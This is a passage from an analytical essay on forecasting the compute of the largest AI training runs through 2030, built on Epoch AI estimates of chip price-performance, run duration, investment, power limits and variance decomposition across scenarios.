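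More recent estimates are higher. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and release prices every 5.03 years. Speed therefore grew 1.62-fold a year and prices 1.15-fold, so speed per dollar grew about 1.41-fold. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, put growth in 16-bit speed at only 1.36-fold a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute gaps of this size to the choice of chips. Earlier studies gave a lot of weight to chips that few developers use, and separated ordinary arithmetic from the work of tensor cores, which are circuits specialized for AI calculations.

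*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, fits trends to Epoch AI's hardware data. The cost of 16-bit computing speed falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much speed as it did the year before. If each chip instead runs in the shortest number format it supports, the cost falls by 41% a year, and a dollar buys 1.69 times as much.

Epoch AI's study of chip sales gives the highest price-performance growth rate that doesn't depend on shorter number formats. It divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. This ratio grew 1.49-fold a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page now shows this figure instead of the previous 1.37.

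| Estimate | Annual growth in price-performance | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's projection (2025) | 1.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs (2022) | 1.33-fold | 4.1-fold |
| *Trends in AI*, previous figure | 1.37-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, speed trend ÷ price trend | 1.41-fold | 5.7-fold |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?*, 16-bit | 1.43-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Epoch AI, chip sales (2026) | 1.49-fold | 7.3-fold |
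| *To Store or To Regenerate?*, shortest format | 1.69-fold | 14-fold |

Raising annual growth in price-performance from 1.3-fold to 1.49-fold doubles price-performance after five years. With investment and duration unchanged, the compute used in the largest run also doubles, which brings crossing dates forward by five or six months if that compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's ranges for performance and price together imply an 80% interval of about 1.15 to 1.51 for annual growth in price-performance, so 1.49 is just inside the top of the interval.

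The two growth rates are not fully comparable. The chip study uses constant 2025 dollars, and without that inflation adjustment the growth is 1.45-fold a year. A forecaster whose investment figures are not adjusted for inflation should use that lower rate. Chips would then be 1.7 times better value than expected after five years, rather than 2 times. The study also leaves out servers and networks, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, so the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

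The short period is a bigger reason for caution. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters with one big jump can't establish a trend very firmly, and the estimated rate would have been quite different if the data had stopped eighteen months earlier. However, a longer comparison from the same study supports the estimate of 1.49-fold growth a year. In constant dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 from 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, and nine years of growth at that rate would give a factor of about 36.

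The study measures performance in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores the same in 16-bit (990 × 10^12 × 16) as in 8-bit (1,979 × 10^12 × 8), although it performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit. Compute thresholds count operations regardless of how many bits each number has, so the 1.49-fold annual growth omits any gain from shorter numbers. If developers halved the length of their numbers once in five years, FLOP/s per dollar would grow about 1.7-fold a year, close to the shortest-format rate in the table.

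Developers can't keep halving precision, because two halvings take them from 16 bits to 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same objection to Huang's law, a popular claim about the speed of GPU progress that compares chips at different precisions. They calculate that mixing precisions nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement. A forecaster should therefore treat a change of precision as a one-off step, with its own probability and date, and leave it out of the long-run growth rate.

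### Utilisation in practice

Published utilisation figures fall near both ends of Epoch AI's 20% to 60% range. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of small Romanian language models, reports utilisation of 48% to 52% for the mid-sized models on four H100s, and much lower utilisation for the smallest and largest. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that an Italian model trained on up to 512 GPUs averaged about 21% utilisation during a 23-day phase, with peaks of 31%.

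Neither was a frontier run. All five Neurograf models together used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. The leading companies probably put more engineering effort into utilisation, but they also have to coordinate many more chips.

Utilisation also varies between the stages of one run. EngGPT2's utilisation fell to about 8% in mid-training and stayed well below 10% in post-training, when developers refine a model's behavior. If a developer uses 70% of its chip time for pretraining at 40% utilisation and 30% for later stages at 10%, the average is 31%. The growth of reinforcement learning could therefore lower the average even if engineers keep improving each stage.

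Past data, by contrast, weakly suggest that utilisation is rising. Epoch AI found growth of about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models for which it had estimates, with a 90% interval that starts at no growth. That trend can't last long either, because from 35%, the middle of Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale, utilisation would reach 64% by 2030, which is above the top of the range. Holding the range constant until 2030, as the projection does, seems reasonable.

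### From 100 days to nine months

For run duration, Epoch AI starts from 100 days, based on runs such as those for Grok-3 and GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives 90 to 100 days for the original GPT-4. At the 10th percentile of the projection, duration never grows, because competition forces developers to release better models often. At the 90th, it grows by 31% a year at first and eventually levels off at about nine months, or 274 days. The high value is thus 2.7 times the low one. (The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 166 days, a little less than the 184 that steady growth of 13% a year gives for the start of 2030.)

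This range leaves less than a one-in-ten chance that the largest run will take under 100 days. That seems low, since a company with a much larger cluster could train a bigger model in less time. If the low value were 50 days, the range would double to a factor of 5.5, still narrower than the range for price-performance.

The growth rates are also lower than the recent trend of 1.4-fold a year, which Epoch AI estimated from 38 frontier language models, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Even the projection's 90th percentile is near the bottom of that interval. If runs followed the trend from 100 days at the start of 2025, they would reach 196 days by the start of 2027, compared with 128 at 13% growth. The difference stops widening once runs reach their maximum length. In 2030, a nine-month run would use only about 1.65 times as much compute as a 166-day run.

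### Why very long runs don't pay

The ceiling on run duration comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline for finishing a model must decide when to buy chips and start training. Starting later gives the run better chips but less time.

Let D be the length of the run in years and T the deadline, so the run starts at time T − D. Let H be the price-performance of chips today, and r its growth rate, in the form of the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The compute that each dollar buys by the deadline is

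**F = D × H × e^(r(T − D))**

Differentiating with respect to D gives

**dF/dD = H × e^(r(T − D)) × (1 − rD)**

This is zero when D = 1/r. The extra time from starting a little earlier outweighs the loss in chip quality only if the run is shorter than 1/r.

If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and nothing else improves, r is ln 1.35 = 0.30 and the best run length is 3.3 years. But training methods also improve, and a developer normally settles on a method at the start of a run. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make compute three times as effective each year, which adds ln 3 = 1.10 to r and shortens the best length to 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the 1.4-fold trend, frontier runs would reach the ceiling around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

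Nearly all of the uncertainty in the ceiling on run duration comes from algorithms. Across Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress, 2-fold to 6-fold a year, the best length for a training run falls from 12.1 months to 5.7. Across its interval for hardware, 1.25-fold to 1.47-fold a year, the best length falls only from 9.1 months to 8.1.

The ceiling is also soft, because compute per dollar changes slowly around the best length. A run of length D achieves rD × e^(1 − rD) of the maximum:

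| Run length | Effective compute per dollar, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 71% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer who trains for a year therefore loses only 6%. One who trains for 100 days loses more but can release models more often.

Sevilla and colleagues also considered the effect of growing budgets. In 2022, they estimated that each year hardware improved 1.32-fold, algorithms improved 1.72-fold, and budgets grew 2.8-fold. Their estimate for algorithms was lower than Epoch AI's current one.

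| What improves while the developer waits | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same three, with new chips joining during the run | 10.2 months |

Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate because developers can add newly bought chips to a run that is already under way, so they don't have to delay the run until their budget grows. That argument works when only hardware and budgets grow, but the last row of the table, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, shows that growing budgets still shorten the best run when algorithms improve too. The new chips have to use the training method chosen at the start, and a run loses more from an outdated method when more of its compute arrives late. With Epoch AI's newer growth rates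 and a budget that triples every year, Sevilla and colleagues' equation gives about six and a half months. Nine months may therefore be too high for a developer whose spending is growing that fast.

Renting has a larger effect, because someone who can rent any number of chips has a reason to wait until just before the deadline and train briefly on a huge number of them. Developers of the largest models can do this only partly, since no cloud provider has that many idle chips, but renting is still another reason to expect shorter runs. Uncertainty about future chips and budgets also discourages long commitments.

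### A rival limit and some actual runs

Epoch AI has also used a limit of one year. In its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the compute of frontier models grows 4.8-fold a year, while the compute that the same clusters could supply in a one-year run grows 3.2-fold. The two become equal in March 2029. That date is rough, because the analysis gives two different 90% intervals for it, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030. A one-year limit would widen the range for duration from a factor of 2.7 to about 3.7.

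*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written by a participant in a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI researchers and Harvard students, tested the formula on 95 past runs. The longest run, in 2019, took six months, which is within every ceiling in the original analysis except the shortest. But developers didn't seem to choose run lengths the way the formula assumes. The average run used a GPU that was two and a half years old, and longer runs got much more compute per dollar, so most developers could have gained by training longer.

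The post gives two reasons why the trade-off may be weak in practice. New chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips. And a developer who buys chips near the deadline can use them for something else afterwards, so buying late wastes less money than the formula implies. Both are good reasons to doubt that 1/r predicts what developers do, but they have opposite effects on its use as an upper limit. If waiting rarely brings better chips, a developer has less reason to keep a run short, whereas being able to reuse chips favors short runs. The post also extrapolates from the longest run of each year to get 6.6 months for 2030, but warns against relying on that figure.

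There is little evidence from 2026 because the leading companies rarely publish training times. Elon Musk announced on April 8 that seven models were training at once on SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 cluster, according to BASENOR's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), an article on a site for Tesla owners. A 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok model was announced as finished on May 25, according to BASENOR's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). If that model was one of the seven, its training took at least 47 days, and possibly much longer. The AI company Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning for its Beam model, using 10,500 GB300s, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This followed pretraining, so a forecaster has to decide whether "run duration" means one stage or all of them.

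Long runs also take chips away from other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by an Epoch AI researcher that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for months, leaving fewer for serving customers and running experiments. The formula for the best run length doesn't account for this displaced work, which grows with every extra week.

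The range for run duration spans a factor of 2 if the upper limit is six and a half months, and a factor of 3.7 if it is a year. The published evidence better supports the lower part of that range. Even with the higher limit, duration is much less uncertain than price-performance.

### A large past contribution and a small future uncertainty

Run duration accounts for a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, which seems to conflict with its low ranking in the sensitivity test. Epoch AI measured the growth rates of chip count, run duration and speed per chip in the largest models. These rates multiply, so each one's share of the total growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

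| | Annual growth since 2018 (80% interval) | Share of compute growth | Growth over five years | High ÷ low after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 (1.50 to 1.91) | 41% | 14-fold | 3.3 |
| Run duration | 1.53 (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% | 8.4-fold | 3.0 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% | 5.6-fold | 1.5 |

A factor's share of past compute growth depends on how much it grew, while its effect in a sensitivity test depends on how uncertain its future value is. Chip speed is the clearest example. At its past rate, it multiplies compute more than fivefold in five years, but its growth has been so steady that the high and low ends of the interval differ by only a factor of 1.5. Leaving chip progress out of a forecast would therefore cause a large error, but assuming the past rate would probably cause only a small one.

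Run duration has grown quickly but can't repeat that growth. Five more years of growth at 1.53-fold a year would turn a 100-day run into one of 2.3 years, far past the length at which a developer would do better to start later. This limit rules out the high outcomes and leaves a range of about a factor of three. It also makes a slowdown in compute growth likely, which forecasters should include in their central estimate. Investment has no comparable limit so close to its present level.

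Past growth in run duration still affects the forecast through investment. Epoch AI inferred that investment grew roughly threefold a year by dividing growth in compute by growth in the other factors. If run duration had actually grown 1.4-fold a year, the same calculation would give only 2.5-fold annual growth in investment.

### Faster chips and shorter runs

Epoch AI's projection leaves out the effect of hardware progress on the best run length, which the formula D = 1/r can estimate. Faster progress raises r and so shortens the best run. If hardware were the only thing improving, raising its growth from 1.3-fold to 1.49-fold a year would cut the best length from 3.8 years to 2.5.

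If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same change shortens the best run length only from 8.8 months to 8.0, or 9%. It also doubles price-performance over five years, so the largest run still grows by about 80%. The link between price-performance and run length is even weaker for developers whose runs are already well below the ceiling, since they don't need to shorten them. Treating the two inputs as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty in the largest run only very slightly.

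## Why does investment outweigh both?

The size of the largest run is proportional to investment, price-performance and run duration, so investment can outrank the other two only by being less certain. Epoch AI gives a factor of about 300 for that uncertainty alongside its sensitivity test, but its scenarios range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. The test moved investment between those two scenario values, so 33 fits the published method.

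The two factors give noticeably different results. The table divides the log-variance of the largest run as in the earlier H100 example, using a factor of 10 for price-performance and 3 for duration:

| Range for investment in 2030 | Investment | Price-performance | Run duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 300 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Factor of 33 | 65% | 28% | 6% |

Investment comes first either way. But Epoch AI calls hardware efficiency and training time "unimportant", and with the narrower range that is fair only to duration. The 80% interval for the largest run then spans a factor of about 76. Knowing the duration exactly would reduce it to 66, and knowing price-performance would reduce it to 39. Knowing investment would reduce it to 13. (Epoch AI was describing the count above 10^26 FLOP, which responds less to all three inputs by 2030.)

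As in the H100 example, these shares assume independent inputs, bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale, and ranges that each cover 80% of the possibilities. The last assumption is the weakest, because the investment figures are "plausible extremes" with no stated probability. Epoch AI's staff forecast 10th and 90th percentiles for investment in 2028, and the scenarios roughly follow the averages of those forecasts, which gives some support for treating the figures as an 80% range. But if $30 billion to $1 trillion is a 95% range, investment and price-performance each have a share of about 45%.

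### The lead opens late

All three scenarios start from similar clusters in 2025, so the range for investment starts close to 1 and widens. The range for price-performance starts out wide, because nobody outside the companies knows what utilisation or number format the largest runs use. If the gap between the investment scenarios opens at a steady rate, the two ranges develop like this:

| Start of year | Range for investment | Range for price-performance |
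|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 2027 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 2028 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 2029 | 16 | 8.3 |
| 2030 | 33 | 10 |

On these assumptions, price-performance is more uncertain than investment until the second half of 2027. A forecaster can narrow the early range for price-performance by working backwards from a recent run whose compute and cluster are both known, and investment would then overtake it sooner. Even so, it is far from clear that investment matters most over the next year or so.

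### Investment as a remainder

Epoch AI inferred the growth of investment by dividing the growth of training compute by the other two growth rates, which gives 4.6 ÷ (1.3 × 1.13), or about 3.1-fold a year. Replacing 1.3 with 1.49, the newer estimate from chip sales, lowers investment growth to 2.7-fold. After five years, the implied spending is half what it would be under the original estimate, but each dollar buys twice as much compute, so the largest run stays the same size.

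A future surprise in chip progress doesn't cancel in this way. Epoch AI's simulation draws price-performance at random while investment stays on its path, which assumes that all of the uncertainty is about the future. Some of it is about past growth, so this assumption probably makes the published intervals a little too wide.

Investment needs to grow only 2.3-fold a year to reach the median scenario's endpoint of $200 billion, while tripling every year would bring it to $729 billion. The cut in the endpoint from about $300 billion doesn't explain the gap, since even $300 billion would need only 2.5-fold growth. With 2.3-fold investment growth and the other two inputs, the compute used in the largest training run grows about 3.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI describes the median scenario as continuing the 4.6-fold trend. At 4.6-fold growth, the largest run of 2030 would use about 1.1 × 10^30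 FLOP, over four times the median scenario's figure.

The slower path may still be the better forecast. Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. That cost depends on chip time, so it rises when runs get longer, even if the cluster stays the same. Run length grows 1.4-fold a year, and dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives 2.5-fold annual growth in the cost of the cluster, which is closer to the $200 billion path than to tripling.

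### What the power check limits

Epoch AI cut its 2030 investment figures because early versions of the scenarios required too much electricity. It estimated the electricity requirement by assuming that developers use only the best available chips and run them all year. Older chips and idle time would both raise the requirement, so the method tends to underestimate it.

The check found no power problem for 2026, when training needed about 1 gigawatt in the median scenario and 5 in the aggressive one, compared with 11 gigawatts of AI data centers already running in 2024. It did find one for 2030, when even the reduced scenarios need about 50 and 700 gigawatts.

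The aggressive scenario needs 14 times as much power as the median, although its largest cluster costs only five times as much. The rest of the increase comes from having 56 models near the frontier instead of 11, which brings the cost of hardware for all training to $13 trillion, nearly half of US GDP. If compute were as concentrated as in the median scenario, a $1 trillion cluster would imply roughly 250 gigawatts of power. Power therefore jointly limits investment and the number of models near the frontier, so Epoch AI could have met the limit by lowering either one.

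The upper limit is also uncertain. Epoch AI chose $1 trillion because the power required is just under the highest estimate in a report by the think tank RAND, which Epoch AI gives as about 700 gigawatts. But elsewhere in the same document, Epoch AI says RAND's forecasts range from 45 to 327 gigawatts. A limit of 327 gigawatts would lower the aggressive figure to about $470 billion. Investment would then vary by a factor of 16, and price-performance would account for 38% of the variance instead of 28%.

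There are also reasons to think that the check overstated the power needed for a given amount of spending. Fifty gigawatts for all training, with a fifth of the compute in a largest run that lasts half a year, means that the $200 billion cluster draws about 20 gigawatts while it runs. Other estimates are much lower:

- In another projection from April 2025, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI gave the leading supercomputer of June 2030 the same $200 billion price but only 9 gigawatts.
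- Epoch AI has separately forecast 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030.
- Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a range that includes the median scenario's 2.5 × 10^29.

Recent purchases also support this. Investors committed $34.5 billion in 2026 to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic that draw a little over 1 gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). At that price, $200 billion buys about 6 gigawatts. If hardware stays that expensive relative to the power it uses, the original $300 billion would pass the check comfortably.

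When power is the limit, the four-factor formula is no longer a good guide to which inputs matter most. Cheaper chips don't help a developer who can't power any more of them. The size of the training run then depends on FLOP/s per watt, which neither projection includes as an input.

Chip production can also limit spending, or at least how much compute it buys. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified advanced packaging (joining the parts of a chip together) and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in 2025. When many companies bid for the same scarce parts, some of the extra money goes into higher prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% by May 2026, most likely because of heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

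This makes investment and price-performance move in opposite directions, at least for a while, which narrows the interval for the largest run. With a correlation of −0.3, the factor of 76 falls to about 42. Over a longer period, heavy investment might speed up chip design, which would raise the correlation.

### Spending in 2026

Spending on AI compute has grown very fast since the projection came out, but the rate varies a lot by company. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and has committed to spending roughly three times that in 2026.

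The growth rates below are in dollars. For the two measured in computing power, the table divides by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in price-performance.

| What grows | Annual growth in dollars | A $3 billion cluster after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | $3.1 trillion |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | $730 billion |
| Epoch AI's median scenario | 2.3-fold | $200 billion |
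| Largest single data center | 2.2-fold | $155 billion |
| All AI chips sold | 1.7-fold | $43 billion |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold | $43 billion |

The last column ranges from $43 billion to $3.1 trillion, a factor of about 70. A forecaster has to decide which of these trends the largest cluster will follow, and that choice alone produces a wider range than Epoch AI's scenarios do. None of the figures is a forecast of the largest cluster, and the highest would fail any check against available power.

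The computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the cloud companies that buy most of them increase their capital spending by about 70% a year. Computing power grows faster because each dollar buys more of it over time. Epoch AI sees some signs that the 2.5-fold rate is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom, another large supplier, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

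Spending has also risen. By the spring of 2026, Amazon had built a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose capital cost Epoch AI estimates at $35 billion. That is more than the conservative scenario allows for the largest cluster in 2030. The comparison isn't exact, because the $35 billion includes buildings, and a site counts as investment in the largest run only if somebody trains a single model on all of it. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, for example, was training seven models at once in April. The conservative figure could still prove right, but only if no developer devotes much more hardware to one run than one site already holds.

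### From a company's budget to one training run

Most of what these companies spend goes to things other than final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of the R&D half probably went to experiments, synthetic data and other work besides final training runs, as it had in 2024. Epoch AI also found that final training runs took a minority of R&D compute at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

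If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and half of it goes to R&D, final runs might take 10% of the R&D budget ($2.5 billion) or 40% ($10 billion). A developer can therefore enlarge its largest run severalfold without buying or renting more chips, if it accepts fewer experiments or slower service. It can also keep its largest run the same size while its total spending triples. Forecasts that estimate the largest run's size from company spending need to allow for both possibilities.

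Even present-day compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power). The interval is wide mainly because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its own products. The interval for OpenAI, which has disclosed its power capacity, is narrower, from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

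Companies may also delay training on purpose, for instance to improve security, but a short delay has little effect on a forecast for 2030. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, postponing it by six weeks leaves the frontier about 16% smaller on any given date. A delay would have to last more than two years to match the effect of the 33-fold range in investment. A delay by one company might not affect the frontier at all if a competitor trains a model of the same size.

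### The case for slower growth

The leading companies' compute can grow faster than the chip industry's output only while their share of that output is modest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two companies with a combined 20% share quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

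That illustration may be generous. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two companies would need all of it before the end of 2029. They would have to slow down well before then, or the industry would have to speed up. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

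OpenAI's plans, as reported in 2025, also included a slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts the company's spending forecasts into computing power, assuming that price-performance keeps improving at its past rate. In that projection, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. OpenAI has since increased its spending very quickly, so those forecasts may be out of date.

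Money is getting tighter for the companies that build the data centers. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or slow their spending.

Construction time is a weaker reason to expect compute growth to slow than it used to be. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* contrasted xAI's first Colossus cluster, finished in 122 days, with Meta's planned Hyperion site, then expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and estimates that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. Still, its list of planned sites has nothing larger than Hyperion. Growth from Colossus 2's 1.5 million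 H100-equivalents in November 2026 to Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028 would be about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.3-fold a year since 2024. Companies may announce bigger sites, or spread one training run over several sites.

### The case for continued growth

The best counterargument is that revenue is growing even faster than spending, which makes threefold annual growth in spending look much less precarious. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

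Lenders have also been willing to pay for hardware before the revenue arrives. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its $50 billion infrastructure program in November 2025, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with it. For most of the chip financing, the manufacturer Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for the debt Broadcom backed. Broadcom and its partners intend to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers this way by 2028. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term.

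That conclusion depends on revenue continuing to grow. Broadcom's guarantee only moves some of the risk that Anthropic can't pay to Broadcom, which earns money from the same boom and so would probably be in trouble at the same time.

The leading developers can also still rent compute from other companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this let a company's compute grow without an increase in chip production, as long as other owners are willing to rent theirs out.

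The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different years. Revenue, loans and unused capacity support fast growth through 2027, while the limits on the companies' share begin to matter around 2028. If the optimist and the pessimist agree about the early 2028 cluster, but the optimist then expects investment to grow threefold a year and the pessimist 1.7-fold, their forecasts for the start of 2030 differ by a factor of about three, which is no more than the uncertainty in run duration.

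A 33-fold range therefore requires the low and high cases to diverge much earlier, such as through a collapse in spending before 2028 at the low end. A forecaster who thinks construction in 2026 has made a $30 billion outcome very unlikely might raise the low value to $100 billion. Investment would then span a factor of ten, and hardware price-performance would matter just as much.

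## Why hold an input fixed and leave its uncertainty in the interval?

Epoch AI "held fixed" hardware price-performance, run duration and the compute distribution, meaning that all three scenarios use the same probability distributions for these inputs. The simulation still draws new values from them every time it runs, rather than using a single value such as a 100-day run, and the spread of the results gives each scenario its 80% band. The gaps between the scenarios come from investment, the total number of models and the number of models near the largest run.

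Forecasters use the word "fixed" in other ways too, with different consequences for the interval:

| Where a forecaster fixes an input | Value of the input | Its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing scenarios | drawn from the same distribution in each scenario | stays in every scenario's interval |
| One-at-a-time test | stays at its central value while another input moves | plays no part until the input's own turn |
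| Factor fixing | stays at one number permanently | disappears from the forecast |

The largest run of 2030 shows why someone comparing scenarios might want to do this. Price-performance has a range of about a factor of 10 and run duration a factor of 3, which together give an 80% interval spanning a factor of about 13 in each scenario:

| Scenario | Central estimate (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) |
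|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3.8 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^28 to 1.4 × 10^29 |
| Median | 2.5 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 to 9 × 10^29 |
| Aggressive | 1.3 × 10^30 | 3.5 × 10^29 to 4.5 × 10^30 |

Neighboring intervals overlap, but the scenarios still differ clearly. If chips turn out better than expected, the largest run grows by the same factor in all three. For any given price-performance and duration, a $1 trillion cluster does 33 times as much computation as a $30 billion one. That gap is due to investment, because the fixed inputs have the same distribution in every scenario. Setting them to single numbers would leave the gap unchanged but make each scenario look much more certain than it is.

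### Different reasons for fixing

Epoch AI fixed price-performance and duration because they have little effect on the count above 10^26 FLOP. A separate scenario for slow chip progress would have looked almost the same as the median one.

That reason doesn't apply to the compute distribution, where the choice of year can change the count by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI fixed it because a histogram is hard to express as a single value. A policymaker can picture a $30 billion cluster and argue about whether spending will stop there, but would struggle to say whether the distribution in 2030 will look more like the one in 2010 or 2017. An input can therefore be missing from the scenarios and still have a large effect on the count.

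The top of the histogram changes between scenarios, and only the underlying historical pattern stays the same. In 2030, the share of models using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute is 4% in the conservative scenario, 7% in the median and 18% in the aggressive one.

Epoch AI lists the distribution as a source of uncertainty in its bands but doesn't explain how the simulation varies it. If every run uses the same pooled histogram for 2010 to 2024, the only uncertainty is which model sizes are drawn. For the median scenario's 235 models out of about 436, random draws give an 80% interval of only about 13 models either way. A change in the distribution's shape could shift the count far more, so the bands would be too narrow unless the simulation also varies the histogram.

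### Uncertainty within and between scenarios

The law of total variance splits a forecast's uncertainty into a part within the scenarios and a part between them. If Y is the model count and S is the scenario,

**Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])**

The first term is the average variance within scenarios, and the second is the variance of the scenarios' mean counts. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) uses the same law in Earth science to separate noise in the data from uncertainty in a model's predictions.

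Here is an example with invented numbers, which are not Epoch AI's:

| Scenario | Probability | Mean count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 100 | 20 |
| Middle | 50% | 200 | 60 |
| High | 25% | 500 | 120 |

The overall mean is 250, so the three scenario means are 150, 50 and 250 models away from it.

**Within scenarios: 0.25 × 20² + 0.5 × 60² + 0.25 × 120² = 5,500**

**Between scenarios: 0.25 × 150² + 0.5 × 50² + 0.25 × 250² = 22,500**

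The total variance is 28,000, of which 80% lies between the scenarios and 20% within them. This split follows from the law of total variance, and *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) derives the first-order sensitivity index from the same law. If the choice of scenario counts as one input, its first-order index is therefore 80%, and the total index of all the fixed inputs as a group is 20%.

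### Why a band is not an overall interval

The calculation needed a probability for each scenario, and Epoch AI doesn't give any. Different probabilities produce quite different answers for the same scenarios. In the invented example, if the counts within each scenario have a bell-shaped distribution, the middle scenario's own 80% band runs from 123 to 277 models.

| Probability of low, middle and high | Variance within | Variance between | Overall 80% interval | Chance that the count falls in the middle band |
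|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 4,360 | 9,600 | 104 to 338 | 66% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 5,500 | 22,500 | 91 to 530 | 44% |
| One third each | 6,133 | 28,889 | 88 to 563 | 32% |

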